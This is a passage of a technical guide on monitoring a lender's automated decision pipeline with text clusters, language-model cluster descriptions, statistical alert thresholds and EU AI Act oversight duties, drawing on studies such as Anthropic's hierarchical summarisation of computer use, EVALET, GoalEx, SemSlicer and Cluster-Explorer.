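Links from a description to particular records let a reader check it quickly. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a second Anthropic system, which the company uses alongside Clio. Clio looks for patterns across many users, while this system usually examines one user at a time. A model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens. Another model call then summarises hundreds of those summaries, classifies any potential harm, and cites representative interactions.

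The method suits behaviour that is harmless once but harmful in bulk. Someone who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm to defraud advertisers. The summarising model is also instructed to report clear harms that aren't on its list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which nobody had listed. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam.

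Human raters judged 96% of the single-interaction summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues give no percentages for the summaries of a user's overall behaviour, but report that they were highly reliable in practice.

Anthropic's reviewers read the overall summary first. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is important because the model chooses the citations. If a description fits 60% of a cluster's members, all five cited records may support it, but only about 12 of 20 random ones will. The lender should copy this practice, but an inspector should also open random records from a few clusters that look fine. Opening records only when a summary looks worrying would miss summaries that are wrongly reassuring.

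### Whether the text helps people

A clear description should save an inspector time, but it could also discourage them from looking further. In *EVALET*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment relevant to both possibilities. Participants checked a language model's grading of horror stories and advertisements written by another model.

Ten people experienced with language models used two versions of a tool. One version split each text into fragments and gave each fragment a short label, a positive or negative rating and a reason. The other gave each text an overall score, a paragraph of justification and a one-line summary. Both versions clustered the labels or summaries on a map.

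| Result | Labelled fragments | Overall summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the grading | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Problems found in the texts | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Confidence in being able to fix the texts' problems (out of 7) | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Perceived workload (out of 7) | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The differences in grading problems and confidence were barely statistically significant, and the other two weren't significant. Participants said that short pieces were easier to check and compare, but some lost sight of the texts as a whole. When participants tried to correct the grading, the version with fragments did slightly better for advertisements and worse for horror stories.

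How participants used the summaries is more relevant to a dashboard. One said that if a text scored 100% and its one-line summary seemed to make sense, "I just move on". Another didn't trust the summaries and ignored them. Seven of the ten relied on the scores to decide which texts to open, often choosing those with 0% or 100%, even when they didn't know why a text had received its score. An inspector who opens only the clusters with the highest decline rates would be choosing in much the same way.

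The study had only ten participants, so its results are suggestive at best. Because both versions had named clusters, it can't show whether people do better with cluster descriptions than without them. It does suggest that a lender should split a description into claims that an inspector can check one by one. For example, "self-employed" and "sent bank statements" could each have their own percentage and a link to the records that don't fit.

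Reading samples isn't a complete safeguard either, since about half of the checkable conclusions in the photograph study by Johnson and colleagues were wrong.

The lender can measure how much its inspectors over-rely on the descriptions by swapping those of a few pairs of clusters in a test copy of the dashboard and counting how many swaps the inspectors notice. To find out whether the descriptions help, it could plant known faults in the data, give half the inspectors the full dashboard and the other half only the figures and records, and compare how many faults each group finds and how long it takes.

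### What EU law asks of overseers

The law will require human oversight of some pipelines. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from a leasing trade association, confirms that these include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Systems for detecting financial fraud are an exception.

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

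- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case
- intervene in the system or stop it safely

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide systems and those that use them. A lender that buys its pipeline would be wise to agree with the vendor on who trains the inspectors and who supplies the monitoring tools.

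These duties don't apply yet. They would have started on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

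Article 14 doesn't mention clusters or dashboards. A dashboard like the lender's could help with monitoring and finding anomalies, but it doesn't give anyone the power to reverse a decision or stop the pipeline. It also adds a second source of automation bias, because inspectors can rely too much on the labelling model's output, while the Act warns about relying too much on the high-risk system's.

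### What a cluster card should contain

A cluster card is the panel that opens when an inspector selects a cluster. The version below uses the lender's running example.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | "Self-employed applicants who documented income with bank statements", with the date, model and prompt version |
| Size | 1,000 of 100,000 applications, from 990 applicants and 14 brokers |
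| Decline rate in this cluster | 62%, compared with 30% for all other applications |
| Decline rate for everyone who fits the description | About 37% |
| Sample the model received | 50 random members, 10 with extreme values, 50 similar outsiders; decisions withheld |
| Test scores | Fits 90% of members; 23% of those who fit are in this cluster; fits members 20 points more often than their nearest neighbours |
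| Exceptions | Two sampled applications have an extracted income one-tenth of the stated income |
| Largest difference within the cluster | Foreign-language statements: 40 applications, 95% declined |
| Human review | Of 100 applications, the pipeline declined 62 and reviewers declined 40; they disagreed about 30 |
| Nearest clusters | Five, measured in the original embeddings |
| Records | Links to the cited members, the exceptions and 20 random members, for staff with access |

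The dashboard should show the two decline rates side by side so that readers don't apply the 62% to everyone who fits the description. It should also show the exceptions without requiring another click.

Many cards will have gaps, since the lender can't afford to have people review every cluster. The lender should mark the missing parts "not tested" instead of leaving them out.

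## Alert rules built on clusters and their descriptions

An alert rule checks new applications automatically and notifies staff when something meets a condition they have set, whereas a dashboard helps only when someone opens it.

The lender can build an alert from a cluster in two ways. A measured alert is based on a number, such as the cluster's size or decline rate, and staff use the description only to understand what the cluster contains. A description rule uses the description itself as the condition. Software checks whether each new application comes from, say, a self-employed person who documented income with bank statements, and sends matching applications to a reviewer.

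A wrong description does more damage in a description rule than in a measured alert. It makes the rule send reviewers the wrong applications and miss ones they should review. A measured alert still fires at the right time, although the description may lead staff to start looking in the wrong place.

### The Fiddler drift method

A measured alert needs a cluster that means the same thing from day to day. The simplest way to get one is to run k-means once, save the centroids, and assign each later application to the nearest one.

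Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe a method of this kind for detecting drift, a change over time in the mix of cases. It runs on the monitoring platform of the company Fiddler AI and has five steps:

1. Embed the texts from a baseline period and cluster them with k-means.
2. Record the share of baseline texts in each cluster.
3. Assign each new text to the nearest baseline centroid, without moving the centroids.
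4. Calculate each cluster's share of the new texts for every day or other period.
5. Compare the two sets of shares with a single score, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

If pᵢ is cluster i's share in the baseline, qᵢ its share in the new period and mᵢ the average of the two, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two periods have no clusters in common.

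One customer, an online design platform, applied the method to its users' search queries. The baseline had 500,000 queries, and the system then calculated a daily score for 1.3 million queries over two and a half months. The score rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. The cause was a change in how the platform's software processed such queries.

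This is close to what the lender wants from an alert. The score showed when something had changed, and people found the cause from the contents of one cluster. Gupta and colleagues report that users asked for this kind of help, so the platform shows example texts and the most distinctive words for each cluster. They chose word lists because they were cheap and fast. A language-model description would cost about 3 cents per cluster, based on the higher estimate for Clio's labelling, so the lender could afford a new one for every alert.

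### One score can hide one cluster

More clusters make the score more sensitive, but each cluster needs enough records for its share to be reliable. Gupta and colleagues tested the method on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews, and found little improvement beyond six to ten clusters. They created or chose fairly broad shifts for these tests, such as a set of posts in which 60% were about science, and used embedding models that are now old.

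Ten clusters would be too few for the lender, and even with 100, the overall divergence score is not a good alarm for a change in one group. Suppose each of 100 clusters normally receives 1% of about 3,333 applications a day, and one cluster's share doubles to 2%. This adds about 0.0012 to the score. On an ordinary day, chance produces a score of about 0.0054, with a standard deviation of about 0.0008, so the doubling raises the score by only 1.6 standard deviations. The cluster's own count rises from 33 to 67, which is nearly six standard deviations. With ten clusters, the same change would raise the overall score by less than one standard deviation.

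The lender should therefore use the divergence to detect broad changes and set separate alerts on individual clusters. Neither will detect a change within a cluster that doesn't affect its size, such as 40 misread applications replacing 40 ordinary ones.

### New records in old clusters

With fixed centroids, every new application goes into an existing cluster, even if it resembles nothing in the baseline. Elizondo, Mao and Yi illustrate this clearly in *Understanding and Monitoring Embeddings in Amazon SageMaker with WhyLabs AI Observatory Platform*, although they meant the example as a demonstration of their product. They saved one centroid for each topic in a collection of newsgroup posts, then simulated a week of new posts and replaced some from the last three days with Spanish translations.

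A drift monitor correctly detected a rise in the share of posts nearest the "for sale" centroid. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the English posts fell over the same days. But the translated posts covered the same topics as the originals, so anyone who relied on the cluster's label would have wrongly concluded that more people were selling things.

The lender can reduce this risk by having a language model describe the new arrivals separately, with the cluster's older members as contrastive examples. It can also monitor how far applications are from their nearest centroid. Suppose it sets a distance limit that 99% of the cluster's baseline members fall within. In a normal month, about 10 of 1,000 members will be beyond the limit. If the document reader begins to misread foreign statements, and the foreign text puts all 40 affected applications beyond the limit, the count will rise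 to about 50, which is far too many to be chance. This can happen without any change in the cluster's size.

### Matching clusters between months

Fixed centroids can't produce a new cluster, so the lender also needs to re-cluster from time to time. It then has to match this month's clusters to last month's. It can't rely on cluster numbers, which are arbitrary, or on names, because a language model may name the same cluster differently each time.

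Matching clusters by their members is safer. Wang and colleagues compare their clusters with known categories by counting the texts that each cluster shares with each category. They then use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, to find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total overlap.

They were comparing two groupings of the same texts, whereas two months of loan applications have no members in common. The lender can create two comparable groupings by assigning last month's applications to both the old and the new centroids. If 900 of an old cluster's 1,000 members also make up most of one new cluster, the two clusters are probably the same for practical purposes, and the lender can keep the old description and history.

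One-to-one matching can make part of a split cluster look new. Suppose 560 members of an old cluster go into new cluster X and 430 into new cluster Y. The algorithm can pair the old cluster with only one of them, so Y may seem new even though last month's applications included the same kind of case. A cluster Z that contains 300 of this month's applications but only 12 of last month's is much more likely to be a real change. A "new cluster" alert should therefore fire only when few earlier applications fall into the cluster. This test is stricter than checking that an earlier run had no matching topic, which is the sort of comparison behind Datadog's "new" labels.

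If the lender upgrades the embedding model, it can no longer use the saved centroids, because distances between old and new embeddings are meaningless. It has to embed the baseline applications again and compute new centroids before it can compare new applications with the baseline.

For most purposes, the lender should probably keep the centroids fixed so that daily figures are comparable, and also re-cluster monthly to look for groups that didn't exist when it chose the baseline.

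### Thresholds for cluster size

A cluster that receives 1,000 applications a month receives about 33 a day. If applications arrive independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is the square root of its average, or about 5.8. A threshold of three standard deviations above the average is

33.3 + 3 × 5.8 ≈ 51

Under a normal approximation, a count exceeds this threshold by chance 0.135% of the time. A larger lender with 500 such clusters makes 15,000 checks in a 30-day month, so it should expect about 20 false alarms. The true number is likely to be higher, because small counts are skewed towards high values. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent arrivals, a count of 51 or more has a probability of about 0.27%, which gives about 40 false alarms a month.

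Raising the threshold to 58 reduces this to about one a month but makes real changes harder to detect. If the cluster's average rises by half, to 50 applications a day, the lower threshold detects the change on about 46% of days and the higher one on 14%.

Lasting changes are easier to detect over longer periods. The cluster normally receives about 233 applications a week. At 50 a day it would receive 350, nearly eight standard deviations more, so a weekly check with a strict threshold would almost certainly detect the rise. The daily check is better for a sudden burst, such as a set of fraudulent applications submitted overnight.

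Applications don't arrive independently, because holidays and advertising campaigns affect many people at once. Mondays may also be busier than Sundays. The lender should compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks and estimate the normal variation from its own records. It can also test the threshold on the past year to see how many alerts staff would have received.

### Thresholds for decline rates

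Suppose the lender declined 62% of the cluster's 1,000 applications in one month and 68% of 1,000 in the next. A common way to judge such a change is to calculate z, the number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two decline rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applications, and p is the decline rate for both months combined, 65%. The standard error is about 2.13 percentage points, so z is about 2.8. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 0.49% of the time.

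This change would be fairly strong evidence if someone had chosen the cluster in advance, but it is weak evidence for the most striking of 500 clusters, because two or three would change this much by chance. Yang and colleagues used a 5% significance level for each of the 26 groups in their tests of SemSlicer. At that level, 500 clusters would produce about 25 false alarms a month.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false alarm across 500 clusters at or below 5%, the test for each cluster can have at most a 0.01% risk, which requires a z of about 3.9. The decline rate would have to rise from 62% to a little over 70% to trigger an alert.

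That standard may be stricter than necessary if staff can tolerate some false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alerts that are false. The lender sorts the clusters from smallest to largest p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large). If it accepts a false share of 10%, the cluster at position i passes when its p-value is at most i × 0.10 / 500. The software finds the last cluster that passes and raises alerts for it and every cluster before it. The rise to 68% would need about 25 clusters with similarly clear changes to trigger an alert. That many changes would suggest that something had happened across the pipeline.

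A change across the whole pipeline could also produce hundreds of alerts with one cause. A 6-point rise in one cluster's decline rate isn't specific to that cluster if the rate among all other applications rose by 5 points in the same month. The alert should report both figures.

Decline rates can rise for good reasons, so the lender may get more from an alert on the gap between the pipeline's decisions and a second opinion. In the example review of 100 self-employed applicants, the pipeline alone declined 26 and the reviewers alone declined 4. When two judges assess the same cases, only their disagreements matter for the test:

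z = (26 − 4) / √(26 + 4) ≈ 4.0

In the cluster of recent movers, the pipeline alone declined 14 cases and the reviewers alone declined another 14, so z is 0. Detecting this problem would require a separate alert on the total number of disagreements.

If the lender knows which decisions were wrong, it could also use a method such as InfEmbed-Rule to choose which clusters to watch. InfEmbed-Rule looks for groups whose accuracy is below a stated threshold.

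### Turning a description into a rule

All the alerts above apply to the members of a cluster. When the lender uses the cluster's description as a rule, the rule applies to every application that fits the description. In the running example, this raises the number of applications covered from 1,000 to 3,900 a month, or from 33 to 130 a day.

The model that applies the rule also makes mistakes. If it wrongly matches even 2% of the applications that don't fit the rule, about a third of the reviewers' work will be on applications the rule wasn't meant to cover.

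The lender could write the rule as a sentence, a yes/no question or a set of conditions on stored fields. Researchers have tested methods for each.

### GoalEx

Wang and colleagues call their method GoalEx, short for goal-driven clustering with explanations. It reverses the usual order by writing the descriptions before forming the clusters. A user states a goal, such as grouping comments by why the writer disliked a summary, and the method works in three steps:

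1. **Propose.** A language model reads samples of the texts and suggests descriptions that suit the goal.
2. **Assign.** Another model decides whether each description is true of each text. Its instructions are to answer "No" when it is uncertain.
3. **Select.** An optimisation program picks a set number of descriptions so that, as far as possible, exactly one fits each text.

In the last step, a text that fits none of the chosen descriptions adds a penalty of 1. A text that fits m of them adds λ × (m − 1), where λ sets the penalty for overlap. Suppose the lender wants two descriptions for 100 applications and λ is 0.5. "Self-employed" fits 60 applications, "salaried" fits the other 40, and "sent bank statements" fits 50, including 40 from self-employed applicants. Choosing "self-employed" and "salaried" gives a total penalty of 0, because every application fits exactly one. Choosing "self-employed"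 and "sent bank statements" leaves out 30 applications and covers 40 twice, for a total penalty of 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50.

This produces a tidy set of categories, but the lender may care most about a category it leaves out. A description of 40 misread applications could improve the objective by at most 40, so the method would choose almost any description of a large group over it. Wang and colleagues leave discovering minority clusters to future work. For alerts, the lender would do better to skip the last step and choose among the proposed descriptions by their decline rates.

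The second step matters most for a live rule. In a test on encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, the model received the correct category descriptions and had to find the matching articles. It found 99% of those about athletes but only 26% of those about artists. Its error rate for accepting wrong articles was at most 3% in any category. Reviewers would have little reason to distrust a rule that worked like this, because almost every application it selected would fit and nobody would look at the ones it missed. The test used a small model from 2022, and newer ones would probably miss fewer.

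On 12 more realistic collections, GPT-4 proposed the descriptions and an early version of Claude assigned the texts to them. The chosen descriptions covered only 66% of texts on average. Wang and colleagues argue that leaving a text out can be better than forcing it into a cluster where it doesn't belong. That seems right for alerts too, so the lender could monitor the share of applications that fit no description. If that share rises from, say, 34% to 40%, the pipeline may be receiving a new kind of case.

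### Semantic slicing

Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer for semantic slicing, which starts from a group that someone already wants to check. A language model answers a yes/no question about every text, with or without example answers in the prompt.

Rare groups are the main difficulty. The most accurate automated setup had an average F1 score of 85 for groups that each made up 12% to 15% of a set of artificial hateful comments, but 57 for groups that made up 0.5% to 2.9% of real online comments. The datasets differ in other ways, and some answers on the real comments were counted as wrong because the reference labels were mistaken. But most of the lender's descriptions would fit only a few percent of its applications, so the lower score is probably the better guide.

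At the prices Yang and colleagues estimated, leaving out the examples would cut the cost of one rule for 100,000 short applications from about $28 a month to $4. Paying people to label the same number would cost about $7,200. Having a person rewrite the question added about $8 per group and raised the average F1 score from 72 to 76. The lender would pay for the rewriting only once, even if the rule runs every day.

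Speed isn't a serious obstacle either. With examples in the prompt, two graphics processors labelled 7.4 texts a second on average. At that rate, running one rule on a day's applications would take less than eight minutes, and running a hundred would take about twelve and a half hours.

Yang and colleagues did the labelling with an open model at temperature 0, so that the same prompt gives the same answer each time. An auditor can then repeat an old decision if the lender has kept the model and the prompt. Repeating the decision doesn't explain why the model answered "yes" for a particular applicant.

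### Cluster-Explorer

Ofek and Somech (2024), in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, describe clusters with conditions on column values rather than with sentences. One example, from a dataset about people's incomes, is "age between 16 and 35 and education level between 4 and 13". In the cluster it describes, 92% of people meet this condition, and 4% of all the people who meet it belong to other clusters.

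Cluster-Explorer judges each rule by three measures. Coverage is the same as recall, separation error is 1 minus precision, and conciseness is 1 divided by the number of conditions. The tool finds rules as follows:

1. It divides each numerical column into ranges of different widths and adds negative conditions for categories, such as "not married".
2. For each cluster, it searches for combinations of at most five conditions that cover at least 80% of members.
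3. It discards any combination with a separation error above 30%.
4. It keeps the rules that no other rule beats on all three measures together.

Users can change these limits. The tool first uses simple decision trees to find the columns that best separate the clusters. This step made it about 14 times as fast, and producing rules for all the clusters in a dataset on a laptop took under a minute on average.

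Ofek and Somech tested Cluster-Explorer on 98 sets of clusters from 19 public datasets. It averaged 0.84 across the three measures, compared with 0.72 for the next-best tool. Twelve people with a background in computer science, who didn't know which method had produced each rule, rated its rules 5.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.7 for the same competitor's. However, the 0.84 partly reflects how short the rules are, and short rules aren't necessarily accurate.

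The average score fell to 0.59 on simulated data with 70 clusters, and the lender has 100. The tests used clusters formed from the columns themselves, but if the lender clusters embeddings of free text, there may be no combination of columns that separates a cluster from its neighbours.

The 30% limit is harder to meet when a cluster is small. A rule that covers 800 of a cluster's 1,000 members can cover at most 342 of the other 99,000 applications before exceeding it. The lender's description has a separation error of 77%, so it would fail.

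### Choosing between them

| | GoalEx | Semantic slicing | Cluster-Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rule | A sentence from a language model | A yes/no question from a person or model | Ranges and categories in stored columns |
| Monthly cost for 100,000 applications | One model judgement per application for each rule | About $4 to $28 per rule | Almost nothing once the rule exists |
| Main errors in tests | Missed up to 74% of matching texts in a category | Average F1 of 72, and lower for rare groups | Worse rules as the number of clusters grows |
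| How an auditor checks a result | Reads the record | Reads the record, or repeats the saved question | Compares the stored values with the rule |

When the relevant facts are in columns, a column rule is preferable. It takes little compute, it gives the same answer every time, and a declined applicant's lawyer could check it. It can still select the wrong people if the stored values are wrong. For example, a rule that selects applicants with incomes below 500 would include people whose higher incomes the document reader had misread as below that amount.

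In the case of the misread applications, a cluster description or its list of exceptions might first reveal that some extracted incomes are a tenth of the stated ones. The lender can then flag every application whose stated income is at least five times the extracted income, without using clusters or language models. This rule will catch the next misread statement on the day it arrives. Semantic slicing is more useful for facts that appear only in free text, such as an applicant's explanation that work is seasonal.

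Description rules find only problems that someone has already put into words. The lender still needs measured alerts for the others.

### What cluster alerts miss

A single serious error won't change a cluster's figures enough to trigger an alert. If the document reader adds two zeros to an income and the pipeline approves an enormous loan, one cluster receives 34 applications that day instead of 33. Tamkin and colleagues likewise say that Clio isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse. To catch such errors, the lender needs ordinary limits on individual decisions, such as a maximum loan that the pipeline can approve without human review.

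Alert rules can also miss slow changes. Suppose a cluster starts at 1,000 applications a month and grows by 3% a month. The first increase is only 30 applications, which is less than one standard deviation of a monthly count, and later increases are not much larger by that measure. An alert that compares each month with the one before would probably never fire, although after a year the monthly count is 1,426, more than 13 standard deviations above the original level.

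Re-clustering each month makes this worse because the centroids move to follow the applications, so the new clusters always fit the current data well. A group can change gradually from established traders to people in their first month of self-employment while each month's cluster still matches the previous one. A labelling model that receives only this month's members cannot detect the change. The lender should therefore keep one old baseline permanently and compare the latest month with it, even after replacing the centroids for daily use.

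### Why Anthropic doesn't enforce rules by cluster

Besides notifying staff, an alert could suspend every account in a cluster or decline every application that fits a description. Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic takes no automated enforcement action based solely on Clio's clusters, because some people in a suspicious cluster will have broken no rules. They add that any such automation would need more rigorous analysis and human oversight to be accurate and fair.

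If the lender froze the whole cluster because of the 40 misread applications, it would also freeze 960 others. If it instead froze every application that matched the description, it would freeze 3,900 and might still miss some of the 40. A more accurate description wouldn't solve the problem, because the 960 do belong to the cluster, and being similar to a problematic case isn't evidence that a person has done anything wrong.

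Automation allows a faster response, which matters because a coordinated fraud could do a lot of damage while the alert waits for a reviewer. For a small group, sending the applications to a person instead of declining them is a reasonable compromise. Reviewing the full cluster at ten minutes per application would take about 167 hours and delay 1,000 people's loans.

### An alert specification

The specification below defines a measured alert on the decline rate of the lender's self-employed cluster. It uses a three-month baseline, which is more reliable than the previous month alone. The lender checks 100 clusters and accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in a given month, so the threshold for z is 3.48.

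| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named member of the audit team, with a deputy |
| Applications covered | Every decided application whose nearest saved centroid is that of cluster 17 |
| Baseline | January to March: 3,000 applications, 1,860 declined (62%) |
| Schedule | First working day of each month, for the month before |
| Condition | z above 3.48 or below −3.48. With 1,000 new applications, this means at least 682 declines or at most 557 |
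| Message | Both decline rates, the change among all other applications, the saved description with its test scores, and a new description of this month's members |
| Human step | Within two working days, a reviewer compares 40 random declined applications with the original documents, then records whether the cause is a fault, a different mix of applicants, a policy change or unknown |
| Action allowed | The alert changes no decisions. If the reviewer confirms a fault, the owner can pause automatic declines for the affected applications and have the pipeline decide them again after the repair |
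| Versions to save | Decision pipeline, record template, embedding model, centroids, labelling model, prompt, description and thresholds |
| After a change to the template, embedding model or centroids | Recalculate the baseline from the original records, and run the old and new alerts together for a month |
| After a change to the labelling model or prompt | Keep the saved description until the new one has passed the same tests |
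| Review | Every three months: plant a known fault, count the alerts that led to a real problem, and compare the cluster with the permanent baseline |

The sample of 40 is large enough that it is likely to include a case of a common fault. If one new fault caused all 62 extra declines in a month with 682 declines, a random sample of 40 declined applications would include at least one of the 62 about 98% of the time. Reading all 40 would take nearly seven hours at ten minutes each. The reviewer should read the applications before either description, so that the descriptions don't determine what they look for.
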